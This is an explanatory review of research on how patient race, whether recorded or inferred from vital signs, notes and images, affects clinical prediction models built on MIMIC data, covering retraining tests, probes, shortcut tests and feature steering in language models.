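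Predictions also changed by different amounts within groups, which the averages don't show. Most White patients' predictions barely changed, but a substantial minority rose noticeably. For Black and Hispanic patients, the changes skewed toward decreases. Measured by SHAP attribution scores, race contributed only modestly, far less than the patient's complaint and less than age, triage score and mode of arrival. A feature can therefore rank low across all patients and still move one group's predictions by several points.

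### How overall accuracy can stay the same

The model's AUROC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it, and its accuracy was 76.75% in both cases. But adding race lowered recall, the share of admitted patients the model flagged, from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients.

The counts below, calculated from the published rates and group sizes, show how these changes cancelled out over the 112,864 visits in the comparison. They are approximate because the rates are rounded.

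| Group | Admitted patients flagged | Other patients wrongly flagged | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +210 | +307 | −97 |
| Black | −735 | −774 | +39 |
| Hispanic | −234 | −309 | +75 |
| Asian | −55 | −41 | −14 |
| Other | −69 | −62 | −7 |
| All | −883 | −879 | −4 |

Adding race made the model miss 735 more admissions of Black patients but raise 774 fewer false alarms for them. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it rose slightly for this group. Across all groups, the model missed 883 more admissions and raised 879 fewer false alarms, a net increase of four errors. Someone who looked only at accuracy would not see this shift from false alarms to missed admissions.

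An average shift of 3 points can lower recall by 10 points because many patients have predictions near the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a patient whose prediction falls from 52% to 48% is no longer flagged. The calibration curves suggest that the shifts were also largest for patients with mid-range probabilities, who are the most likely to cross the threshold.

AUROC stayed flat for a related reason. Adding race mainly reorders patients from different groups whose predictions were already similar. Some of these pairs move into the right order and others into the wrong one, but most pairs of patients keep their original order.

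Weighted by group size, the shifts average about −0.1 points, so the model with race predicts almost the same total number of admissions but distributes them differently between groups.

### Admission as a doctor's decision

The lower predictions for Black and Hispanic patients match the hospital's past decisions slightly better. In the comparison data, the admission rates of White and Hispanic patients differed by 18.4 points. If the model with race reproduces that gap, as its generally good calibration suggests, the model without race predicted a gap of about 11.5 points from age, complaint and the other inputs, and adding race supplied the remaining 6.9 points.

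A closer match to the hospital's decisions is better for patients only if those decisions were right. Patients also influence the outcome, since some refuse admission and others insist on it. The data don't distinguish these cases.

In *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for unequal decisions in the same emergency data. They paired patients from different groups who had similar triage scores, vital signs, complaints and other illnesses. Compared with similar White patients, the odds of admission were 26% lower for Black patients, 32% lower for Hispanic patients and 13% lower for Asian patients.

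Their list of adjustments omits age, which is a serious gap. The odds of admission were more than four times as high for patients in their eighties as for patients under 30, so if White patients were older on average, age could account for part of the difference. The models of Licoppe and colleagues did include age, and race still shifted their predictions, but those models had no direct record of patients' other illnesses. Neither study could adjust admission decisions for insurance, because the hospital's data include it only for admitted patients. Unequal treatment and differences in illness and insurance all remain possible explanations.

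Coggan and colleagues also found that the odds of nurses rating a patient as urgent were 24% lower for Black patients than for comparable White patients. Both models that Licoppe and colleagues compared use the triage score as an input. If race influenced some of those ratings, it still affected the model without a race column through the score, and the retraining test would not count that effect.

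### Deaths among small groups in intensive care

In *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*, Karim, Pias and colleagues (2025) applied a retraining test to models that predict deaths in intensive care. Their method, DiffImp, compares models trained with no demographic attributes, with sex only, with race only, and with both. They used 48 hours of data from MIMIC-III and eICU to train an LSTM, a Transformer and BERT, a language model that received the measurements as text.

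In MIMIC-III, adding race to the LSTM lowered recall from 0.79 to 0.46 for Asian patients who died. Adding race to the Transformer lowered recall from 0.90 to 0.60 for Hispanic patients who died.

Both results are based on very few deaths. The test set had 3,236 patients. If it matched the dataset's overall proportions, about 87 were Asian and about 11 of those died, so the fall in recall amounts to three or four patients. Karim and colleagues' percentages for changed predictions instead fit 63 Asian patients and 13 deaths, which would make the fall about four patients per run. The result for Hispanic patients amounts to about three patients.

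Karim and colleagues trained each model only three times per setting, with different starting weights. They report that the differences in performance were not statistically significant, and acknowledge that some changes may come from retraining rather than the demographic attributes. With three runs and no matched starting weights, the experiment can't separate these two causes.

Another problem is that the researchers chose a new alarm threshold for every model and setting. The LSTM's threshold ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 on MIMIC-III, so a patient with a predicted risk of 0.20 would count as a predicted death at the lowest threshold and a predicted survivor at the highest. Thresholds generally rose when the researchers added demographic attributes. The LSTM's recall fell for all four racial groups when they added race, but a higher threshold alone would lower recall.

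Other results are inconsistent. Adding race raised the Transformer's balanced accuracy for Asian patients in MIMIC-III from 0.78 to 0.85 (balanced accuracy is the average of recall for deaths and the share of survivors correctly identified). Adding sex and race together lowered the LSTM's recall in MIMIC-III but raised it from 0.58 to 0.62 in eICU. If race had a strong and consistent effect on these models, the results should agree more closely.

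DiffImp therefore gives reason to examine small groups separately, but doesn't establish that race harms predictions for Asian or Hispanic patients. A repeat would need many more runs, a fixed threshold and a measure of chance variation. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a study of ICU mortality models, is a useful template. The researchers trained each model with five seeds, compared the models on the same resampled patients, and reported variation between seeds separately from the uncertainty due to the limited number of test patients.

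### Removing all demographic attributes from a stroke model

Cummins, Gerber and colleagues (2025), in *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, removed whole categories of inputs from a model that predicts deaths among stroke patients. They trained the model, which uses XGBoost to combine many small decision trees, on 2,791 MIMIC-IV admissions and tested it on another 698. Stroke patients are a demanding test case because age strongly affects their chances of survival.

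Removing age, sex, language, race and marital status together left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.859 instead of 0.860. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision, fell further, from 0.519 to 0.483, but only 96 patients in the test set died. Recall fell from 57.3% to 53.1%, which means the model correctly predicted 51 of those deaths instead of 55.

| Inputs removed | AUROC | F1 | Recall |
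|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.860 | 0.519 | 57.3% |
| Demographic attributes | 0.859 | 0.483 | 53.1% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.867 | 0.514 | 59.4% |
| Vital signs and bedside assessments | 0.814 | 0.493 | 58.3% |

Removing the laboratory tests raised the AUROC by 0.007. Blood tests contain real information about a patient's condition, so changes of this size are probably noise. Cummins and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.858 to 0.861 for the full model's AUROC, which is much too narrow for a test set with 96 deaths. A standard formula gives a margin of about 0.05 in each direction, although comparing two models on the same patients would be more precise.

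The result suggests that the other inputs can largely replace demographic attributes in ranking these patients. It can't show how much the full model relied on race, because the researchers removed five attributes at once, and age could account for the whole effect. They also reported performance by race only for the full model, so a shift between racial groups like the one in the admission study could have gone unnoticed.

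### Changing one patient's entry

Researchers have mainly used the third test on large language models, which can make predictions from a record written as text without any training on the task. The same model processes both versions of the record, so the comparison avoids retraining noise.

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, built such a test from 1,001 MIMIC-IV patients. They changed each patient's ethnicity to each of the four other categories, which gave 4,004 altered records, and asked eight language models to predict death and length of stay. They tested each record both as the original admission note and as a short template with only the demographic attributes and vital signs. The template makes it easier to attribute a change in the prediction to the altered entry, while the full note is closer to what a hospital would use.

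They measured how much the predicted probabilities changed and how often the most likely outcome changed. The second measure can miss large changes in predicted risk here because only 7% of the patients died. A model that raised someone's risk of death from 5% to 15% because of their ethnicity would still predict survival.

*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) extends the test to combinations of sex and race. The researchers took each emergency record in a small public sample of MIMIC-IV and wrote 12 versions of it, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. They then compared the urgency ratings that language models gave the versions.

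These language models learned from text outside MIMIC, so their responses don't show what a mortality model learns from the Boston records. Researchers would have to change the race entries in the records given to a model trained on MIMIC, and repeat the test on several trained copies because the copies can respond differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared two LSTMs that predicted kidney injury from hospital records and differed only in their random seed. When the researchers altered the time of day and the laboratory orders in the records, both models changed some of their decisions, but mostly for different patients. The average effect of a race entry on a group may be stable across copies of a model even if it affects different patients in each copy.

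## Race inferred from vital signs, notes and images

Deleting the race column from patient records leaves much of the information about race in the other data, where a model can still use it. Researchers have predicted patients' recorded race from four vital signs with an AUROC of 0.74, from nurses' notes with an AUROC of 0.83, and from chest X-rays with an AUROC above 0.9. It is harder to tell whether a model that predicts death or disease uses this information. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the information inside a model, and their results are mixed.

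### Four vital signs

*Bias in vital signs* tested whether a model could recognise race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. It used eICU data and included only stays with repeated measurements of all four, which left 10,763 stays. White patients accounted for 85% of these, Black patients for 10% and Hispanic patients for 5%.

A model might predict a patient's race only by detecting a disease that is more common in one group. To reduce this risk, the researchers matched patients from different groups on admission diagnosis, sex, age (within five years) and APACHE IV, a severity-of-illness score. They then trained models to predict each patient's group from the first 24 hours of readings.

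| Groups compared | Patients per group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 844 | 0.74 |
| Hispanic and Black | 222 | 0.74 |
| Hispanic and White | 392 | 0.67 |

An AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to classifying about two in three patients correctly when the groups are equally large. The same model would identify individuals much less reliably in an ordinary ICU. If 10% of the patients are Black and the model classifies two-thirds of each group correctly, fewer than one in five of the patients it labels as Black will be Black. A mortality model could still use such weak information, because small changes to many patients' predicted risks can shift a group's average.

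The matching was not exact, and the median age was 59 for Black patients and 63 for White patients. When the researchers matched 1,064 patients on exact age, the AUROC was 0.78, so the age difference doesn't explain the result.

To find the source of the information, they repeated the test with fewer inputs. Both versions included heart and breathing rates. The AUROC was 0.72 when pulse oximeter readings were added and 0.60 when arterial oxygen measurements were added instead. Neither figure isolates the effect of the oxygen readings, but the difference suggests that the oximeter is a source. This fits the clinical evidence that oximeters read too high on dark skin. The median oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while the arterial medians were almost the same (97.6% and 97.4%).

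Blood pressure was less predictive, with an AUROC of 0.64 from an arm cuff and 0.63 from an arterial line. The frequency of measurements gave only 0.57. A model that used only measurements from inside the body still reached 0.64, and the researchers could not explain why. They suggest that the severity score may be less accurate for some groups, or that doctors may select patients for an arterial line differently.

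These figures may understate how well race can be predicted from vital signs. Logistic regression reached 0.73 with the oximeter inputs but 0.61 with all the vital signs. Adding inputs can't remove information, so there were probably too few patients for the model to learn which inputs were useful.

### Nurses' notes

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried to predict race from nurses' notes after removing explicit mentions of it. They used notes on 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III and 29,807 patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York, all recorded as Black or White. They removed words such as "African-American", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". From the Columbia notes, they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names.

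The best model, which counted how often each word appeared across all of a patient's notes, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on MIMIC and 0.78 on Columbia.

Some of the words that predict race reflect differences in illness. "Sickle", "asthma" and an abbreviation for high blood pressure predicted that a patient was Black. Words describing skin, such as "reddened", "pale" and "bruising", predicted that a patient was White. There is no medical reason for Black patients to bruise less, so Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing skin damage on dark skin, although word counts alone can't establish this.

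Some words suggest differences in how nurses wrote about patients. Nurses mentioned a husband in the notes of 64% of married White women in MIMIC and 50% of married Black women. "Difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients. The word has several uses (a "difficult stick" is a patient whose veins are hard to find), but "very difficult" was also more common in Black patients' notes.

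The word "Russian" was a strong sign that a patient was White in both hospitals, so the notes still contained fairly direct clues about origin. Deleting such clues would not be enough to hide a patient's race. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the MIMIC notes, the AUROC fell only to 0.73.

They also asked 42 doctors to guess the race of ten MIMIC patients, five Black and five White, from the edited notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Those who said they had "some idea" were right only 40% of the time. So a doctor reviewing a model's inputs probably wouldn't notice that they revealed race.

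The survey is weaker evidence that models are better than doctors at this task. The researchers chose four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. On those ten notes, the model would have done no better than the doctors.

### A simulated treatment decision

Adam and colleagues tested whether a model could pass on a racial bias through notes alone by combining real notes with invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC and randomly assigned half of them an invented condition that required treatment. The simulated doctors treated White patients with the condition more often than Black patients with it, for example 80% compared with 70%.

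A model learned to predict these decisions from the edited notes and a flag for the condition, without receiving the patient's race. When the treatment rates in the training data differed by 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by about 3 points, and a 30-point difference in the data led to a difference of nearly 10. Averaged over 100 simulations, the model reproduced about a third of the bias.

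Because the researchers built the bias into the simulation, they know the model used racial information in the notes. But the simulated condition was random, so race was the only information in the notes that could help predict treatment. Real notes also describe the clinical reasons for a decision, and a model might rely mostly on those. The one-third figure is therefore not an estimate of how much bias a real model would pass on.

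### X-rays and heart scans

Images reveal more about race than notes or vital signs do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict race from several collections of scans, including MIMIC-CXR, the chest X-rays from Beth Israel. When they tested the networks on other hospitals' data, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans. For mammograms it was 0.81. Radiologists generally can't recognise race from such images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a general-purpose X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 MIMIC images and reports that the model encoded more demographic information than the radiologists could see.

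Gichoya and colleagues could not explain how accurately models predicted race from images by differences in age, sex, disease or body build. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the diagnoses in MIMIC gave 0.54 to 0.61. All four factors together gave only about 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images.

The information was also spread throughout the image. A network could usually identify race from one-ninth of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole. It could still identify race after a filter had removed everything a person would recognise as anatomy. Developers therefore can't remove information about race by covering part of the image.

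Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). They trained models on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested them on videos from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The AUROC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race.

Duffy and colleagues then varied the proportion of men among the White and non-White patients in the training data, from half of each group to all of the White patients and none of the non-White patients. The AUROC for race rose from barely above chance to 0.85 as this difference grew, because a model could detect a patient's sex and use it to predict race. Varying the patients' ages had a similar effect. A list of each patient's diagnoses predicted race about as well as the videos did, with an AUROC of 0.62.

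The two studies can both be right if echocardiograms contain little information about race beyond its association with age, sex and disease, while X-rays contain more. But Gichoya and colleagues could test only the confounders they had thought of and had data on. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the direction from which staff take an X-ray contributes substantially to race recognition. The direction depends partly on whether a patient is well enough to stand, so some of the information about race may come from how hospitals produce the images.

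Even if confounders account for all of the information about race in the data, a model can still use that information. Whether it comes from confounders matters more when the model moves to another hospital, where the same confounders may not correlate with race.

### Encoded information and used information

All these studies trained a model to predict race. A model trained to predict disease may not use the same information, so researchers also examine its internal representation, the list of numbers it calculates from a patient's data before making a prediction.

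The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict an attribute from these numbers while the original model stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the original model encodes the attribute. The original model uses the attribute only if changing the encoded information would change its predictions.

Suppose a model turns each X-ray into two numbers, one for the size of the heart and one for a pattern that differs between Black and White patients. It then calculates a score for heart disease:

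score = 3 × heart size + w × racial pattern

A probe can predict race from the two numbers equally well whatever the value of w. Its accuracy is therefore the same for a model that encodes race but doesn't use it (w = 0) as for one in which race affects every score (w = 0.5).

Models may encode race simply because it affects the image. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using X-rays from MIMIC and CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Glocker's group found about as much racial encoding in disease-detection models as in a network trained on ordinary photographs. The photograph network had never learned to diagnose anything, so it can't have encoded race as a shortcut to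 a diagnosis. The similar amount of encoding suggests that disease training added little racial information to the other models.

### Encoding and unequal errors

If models use encoded race or age as a shortcut, those that encode it more strongly might make errors that differ more between groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on the MIMIC X-rays in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained 3,456 models to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any disease.

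For each model, they used a probe to measure how strongly it encoded race, sex, age or a combination of race and sex. They also calculated a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease. For age, this gap was as large as 30 percentage points.

Models that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that detected the absence of disease, 0.71 for race in models that detected fluid, and 0.59 for sex in models that detected a collapsed lung.

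These correlations are consistent with the models using shortcuts but don't prove that they do. The models differed in their training settings, which could affect both the encoding and the errors. For example, a setting that made a model better at detecting signs of ageing might also make it worse at detecting disease in old people, even if the model didn't use age to predict disease.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tried five corrections:

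- showing the model more examples from smaller groups
- giving more weight to the group with the worst results
- training the model so that a second network can't recognise a patient's group from its internal representation
- doing the same separately for patients with and without the disease
- averaging the model's weights over the course of training, a general method for making models more robust.

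Several of these corrections nearly closed the gaps on MIMIC with little or no loss of AUROC. The rates at which uncorrected models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients, and some corrected models removed this difference.

The corrections worsened calibration. Among models that predicted the absence of disease, those with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups (correlation −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race). A model could therefore miss disease equally often in two groups while its predicted probabilities were less reliable for one of them.

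### The same models at other hospitals

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models that were accurate on MIMIC were generally accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. The researchers compared fairness gaps on MIMIC with gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute. In five combinations, models that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three, the relationship between the two gaps was positive but weak.

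One model was transferred in the opposite direction, from another hospital to Beth Israel. On CheXpert, where it was trained, it misclassified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. When the same model was applied to MIMIC images, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap of 3.2 points.

Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave fairer results at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap on MIMIC. Training a model against a second network, itself trained to predict the patient's group, produced the smallest average gap at other hospitals. This is some evidence that encoded demographics contribute to unfairness, because a shortcut learned from Boston data may fail elsewhere.

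There is less evidence for race than for age and sex, because only one of the five outside collections, CheXpert, records race. The average covers 42 combinations of collection, disease and attribute, of which at most eight can have involved race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the version published in *Nature Medicine*, repeats that encoding *could* lead to bias.

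### Testing for a shortcut

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, went further by deliberately changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute. Their test, called ShorT, has four steps:

1. Give a disease model a second output that predicts the attribute, such as age.
2. Train many versions of the model. In some, the training signal from the second output strengthens the encoding of age. In others, the researchers reverse the signal to weaken it.
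3. Measure each version's encoding, accuracy and fairness.
4. Check whether fairness changes systematically with encoding.

Weakening the model's encoding of age should make its errors more equal if the model uses age as a shortcut, and should leave fairness about the same if the encoding is incidental. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly than most researchers do, as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without much improving accuracy.

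The researchers first tried the method on models that detect fluid around the lungs. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average, and age encoding was weakly correlated with unfairness (0.22 in absolute value). When the researchers selected patients so that the age difference was 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, it disappeared. The test therefore responded as it should when they made the shortcut stronger or weaker.

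This experiment also shows that a probe reveals little about fairness. Among models that encoded age about equally well, error rates differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the biased data.

Brown and colleagues tested models that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert chest X-rays. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to have less equal errors between Black and White patients (a correlation of 0.47 across 123 models). Some versions that encoded race less strongly than the original model were fairer and just as accurate. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that an image model used race as a shortcut.

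A model that recognised skin conditions was much worse at detecting acne in older people. It encoded age strongly, and acne patients were on average nearly 19 years younger than other patients. But changing how strongly the model encoded age had no statistically significant effect on fairness, so Brown and colleagues concluded that an age shortcut was probably not the main cause. Acne may look different in older people, or the training data may have included too few older people with acne.

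The correlation was only slightly weaker for acne (0.18 in strength), which counted as no shortcut, than for fluid in the original data (0.22), which counted as one. The test also doesn't measure how much a shortcut affects patients. It is more convincing when the correlation is strong, as it was for race and enlarged hearts.

### Removing race from the internal representation

A more direct approach is to remove the encoded attribute and see whether the predictions change. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using six image models and 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 MIMIC patients. None of the models had been trained on these X-rays. Four were trained on everyday pictures, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays from another collection.

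For each attribute, the researchers calculated how the numbers in the model's internal representation changed with it on average and subtracted that part. They then retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained. If its AUROC fell, the classifier had depended on the attribute.

| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for the attribute | Fall in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
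| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The probe predicted sex and race more accurately than heart failure, but removing heart failure reduced performance far more than removing sex or race. Across 24 attributes, the size of the reduction depended mostly on how closely the attribute was associated with the diseases in the records. The models' accuracy in detecting disease still differed between racial groups, by an average AUROC of 0.069. Kim and colleagues link this gap to differences in how common the diseases were in each group.

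The small fall for race doesn't rule out an effect on patients. In the retraining test on MIMIC's emergency data, adding the race column lowered recall for Black and Hispanic patients but barely changed the AUROC. Kim and colleagues compared AUROCs, so they could have missed a similar change in recall.

Their main method also removes only what a linear probe can detect. A more flexible probe could still predict race from the altered representation with an AUROC of 0.91. The researchers repeated the test for five attributes with a method that removes more complex patterns, and race and sex again mattered least. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical image models, also warns that bias can survive this kind of removal.

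Removing information about race can also make a model seem to rely on race more than it does. In the earlier example, suppose w is 0 but Black patients in the data have larger hearts on average. Subtracting the average difference between the groups would change the number for heart size, and therefore the score, even though the model never used the racial pattern. Accuracy could then fall because the model lost real information about the heart.

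Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a clearer effect on fairness. Removing sex, race and age together from the internal representations of CheXpert images reduced the differences between age groups in how often a model classified sick patients as healthy. Kim and colleagues had found no such improvement when they removed age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, but they measured the gap between age groups in AUROC, which doesn't change when all of a group's scores shift together.

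The same approach could test a mortality model trained without the race column. Researchers would remove race from the model's internal representation, retrain the last step and compare each group's average predicted risk before and after. Repeating the test while removing random patterns of the same size would show how much of the change came from removing any pattern, rather than race in particular.

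### A race-linked feature in language models

Language models encode race in text, and researchers have begun to look for the parts of the model responsible. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers, which is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time:

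h ≈ Wz + b

Here h is the model's list of numbers for one token, z contains the strength of each feature, and W and b convert the features back into the model's numbers. Most entries in z are zero, so researchers can look at the text that activates a feature and work out what it represents.

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied this method to two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They ran MIMIC-III discharge summaries through each model and an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. For every summary, they recorded each feature's highest strength, then trained a probe to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or White.

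In both models, the most useful feature responded to the term "African-American". Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but this feature alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More worryingly, it responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, imprisonment and a fight with the police.

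The labels supplied with such features can be misleading in a hospital setting. One feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to mentions of replacement heart valves in the summaries. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new labels based on clinical text.

### Changing the feature

To test whether the feature affected the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace increased it artificially, a technique called steering:

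new strength = old strength + α × strength of the most active feature

They did this while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays and predicted whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature linked to White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' explanations never gave race as a reason, so a doctor who read only the explanation would not have known that race had affected the answer.

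The experiment shows that the feature can change a clinical judgement, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose the value of α partly because it produced many "yes" answers. The feature also responds to violence and imprisonment, so increasing it may have added those associations along with race. The model's answers might change much less when it simply reads that a patient is Black.

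A more realistic test supports this. The researchers inserted either "African-American" or "white" into the same patient's record and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of a certain condition. They also asked it whether to offer pain medication in invented cases. The answers differed by race in all five combinations of task and model, but by far less than with steering. The difference would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 54% for cocaine abuse and to 62% for uterine fibroids, where it was largest. In the pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

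### Where mitigation failed

Ahsan and Wallace also tried to reduce bias by setting the race-linked feature to zero, which worked in a simple task. When they asked the smaller model to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Telling it to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46%.

In the more realistic tasks, switching off all the features the researchers could link to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, hardly worked. It slightly reduced the racial difference for fibroids and for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and had no effect in the other three cases. Switching off features in five layers instead of one didn't help. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the difference in four of the five cases, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and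 made the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be harder to separate from medical concepts in real notes than in a simple invented case. If so, removing everything related to race would also remove information a doctor needs.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used steering to show that racial information affected a language model's mortgage decisions, but a sparse autoencoder found no feature for race. The information may have been spread over many features, or the autoencoder may have had too few. Failing to find a race feature is therefore not evidence that a model ignores race. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) proposes another way of adjusting a model's internal state in clinical tasks. It reduces errors caused by irrelevant features but doesn't eliminate them.

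In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied individual neurons instead of autoencoder features. They used sentences from MIMIC-III notes that either stated a patient's race or hinted at it by mentioning a language or country. In three language models, direct mentions and hints involved partly different neurons. The neurons for direct mentions corresponded to words such as "Asian" or "African", while the neurons for hints corresponded to places such as Russia or Haiti.

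The models made different errors when they inferred race from indirect clues alone. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, while Mistral's most common error was to label White patients as Black. Hu and colleagues reversed the effect of the neurons linked to the wrong answer. When they targeted the neurons linked to direct mentions of race, the wrong label disappeared, and the models gave the correct one in 75% to 100% of these cases. Part of this improvement is expected, because ruling out one of three possible answers makes the correct one more likely. The Mistral test covered only about 16 patients. The researchers didn't check whether the same neurons affect diagnoses or treatment recommendations.

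In Llama, the neurons for hints about Asian origin were more active than those for direct mentions, but changing the hint neurons affected the answer less. High activity, like a successful probe, can therefore indicate information that has little influence on the answer.

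## Leaving race out, keeping it in or constraining the model

A model can still use race after the race column is deleted, but keeping the column isn't necessarily better. The choice depends mainly on whether the recorded outcomes reflect patients' true risk. If they do, leaving race out can make predictions less accurate for minority patients. If past undertreatment or missing diagnoses distort the outcomes, a model with the race column will reproduce the distortion. Developers can also constrain a model so that its errors are more equal between groups, but on MIMIC data the benefits have been uncertain and researchers have rarely measured all the drawbacks.

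### The case for removing race

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) reviews medical formulas that adjust their results for race. One of them, the American Heart Association's heart-failure score, predicts death in hospital, as the MIMIC mortality models do. It adds three points for any patient who isn't Black, so a Black patient gets a lower predicted risk than a White patient with the same age, blood pressure and test results. The association gives no reason for the adjustment. Since doctors may use the score to decide on referrals and resources, it could direct care away from Black patients. A model trained on MIMIC could learn a similar adjustment, because Black patients in those records died slightly less often than White patients.

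Vyas and colleagues argue that race is a poor guide to biology because people vary more genetically within racial groups than between them. They think most racial differences in large datasets reflect the effects of racism, and that adjusting a formula for race treats those effects as fixed facts about patients. The categories are also crude. A formula for predicting vaginal birth after a caesarean has one correction for Black patients and another for Hispanic patients, but guidelines don't specify whether a Black Dominican woman should get both.

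A model can also predict lower need for patients who were undertreated in the past. Vyas and colleagues cite a widely used tool that predicted patients' risk from their past healthcare costs. The health system had spent more on White patients, so the tool gave them higher risk scores than Black patients. The tool did not use race as an input, so deleting a race column would not have fixed this.

The statistical evidence for some adjustments is weak. A score for diagnosing kidney stones gives patients who aren't Black 3 extra points out of a possible 13, but a later study of other patients found that race did not predict kidney stones. The caesarean formula includes race and ethnicity but not marital status or insurance, although its developers found that those also predicted the outcome.

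Vyas and colleagues still want researchers to record race and study disparities. Before a formula adjusts for race, they want doctors to ask whether the evidence is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the difference, and whether the adjustment would reduce or worsen inequities.

Many medical societies have since moved towards removing race. Obstetrics and nephrology had dropped it from major formulas by 2021, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, and European and American lung societies endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician welcomes new heart-risk equations that leave race out. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (2025) found race or ethnicity in only 1.9% of the decision tools on MDCalc, a popular website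 for doctors.

### The case for keeping race

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, consider a doctor who wants the best expected outcome for one patient. Extra information can't make the doctor's best choice worse on average, because the doctor could ignore it. Any variable that changes the probability of illness should therefore improve decisions for patients of every race. The argument doesn't require race to cause the illness, and it allows doctors to replace race with better measures, such as genetic data or exposure to pollution, once they have them.

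Manski and colleagues extend the model to two periods to allow for structural racism. In the first, social conditions make some patients sicker than others, and in the second, a doctor treats them. They conclude that society should address those social conditions in the first period, while the doctor should still use all the available information in the second.

This conclusion holds only if the predicted probabilities are correct for the outcome that matters to the patient. The tool that used healthcare costs does not meet this condition. Real models also learn from limited data, so an extra variable can make predictions worse.

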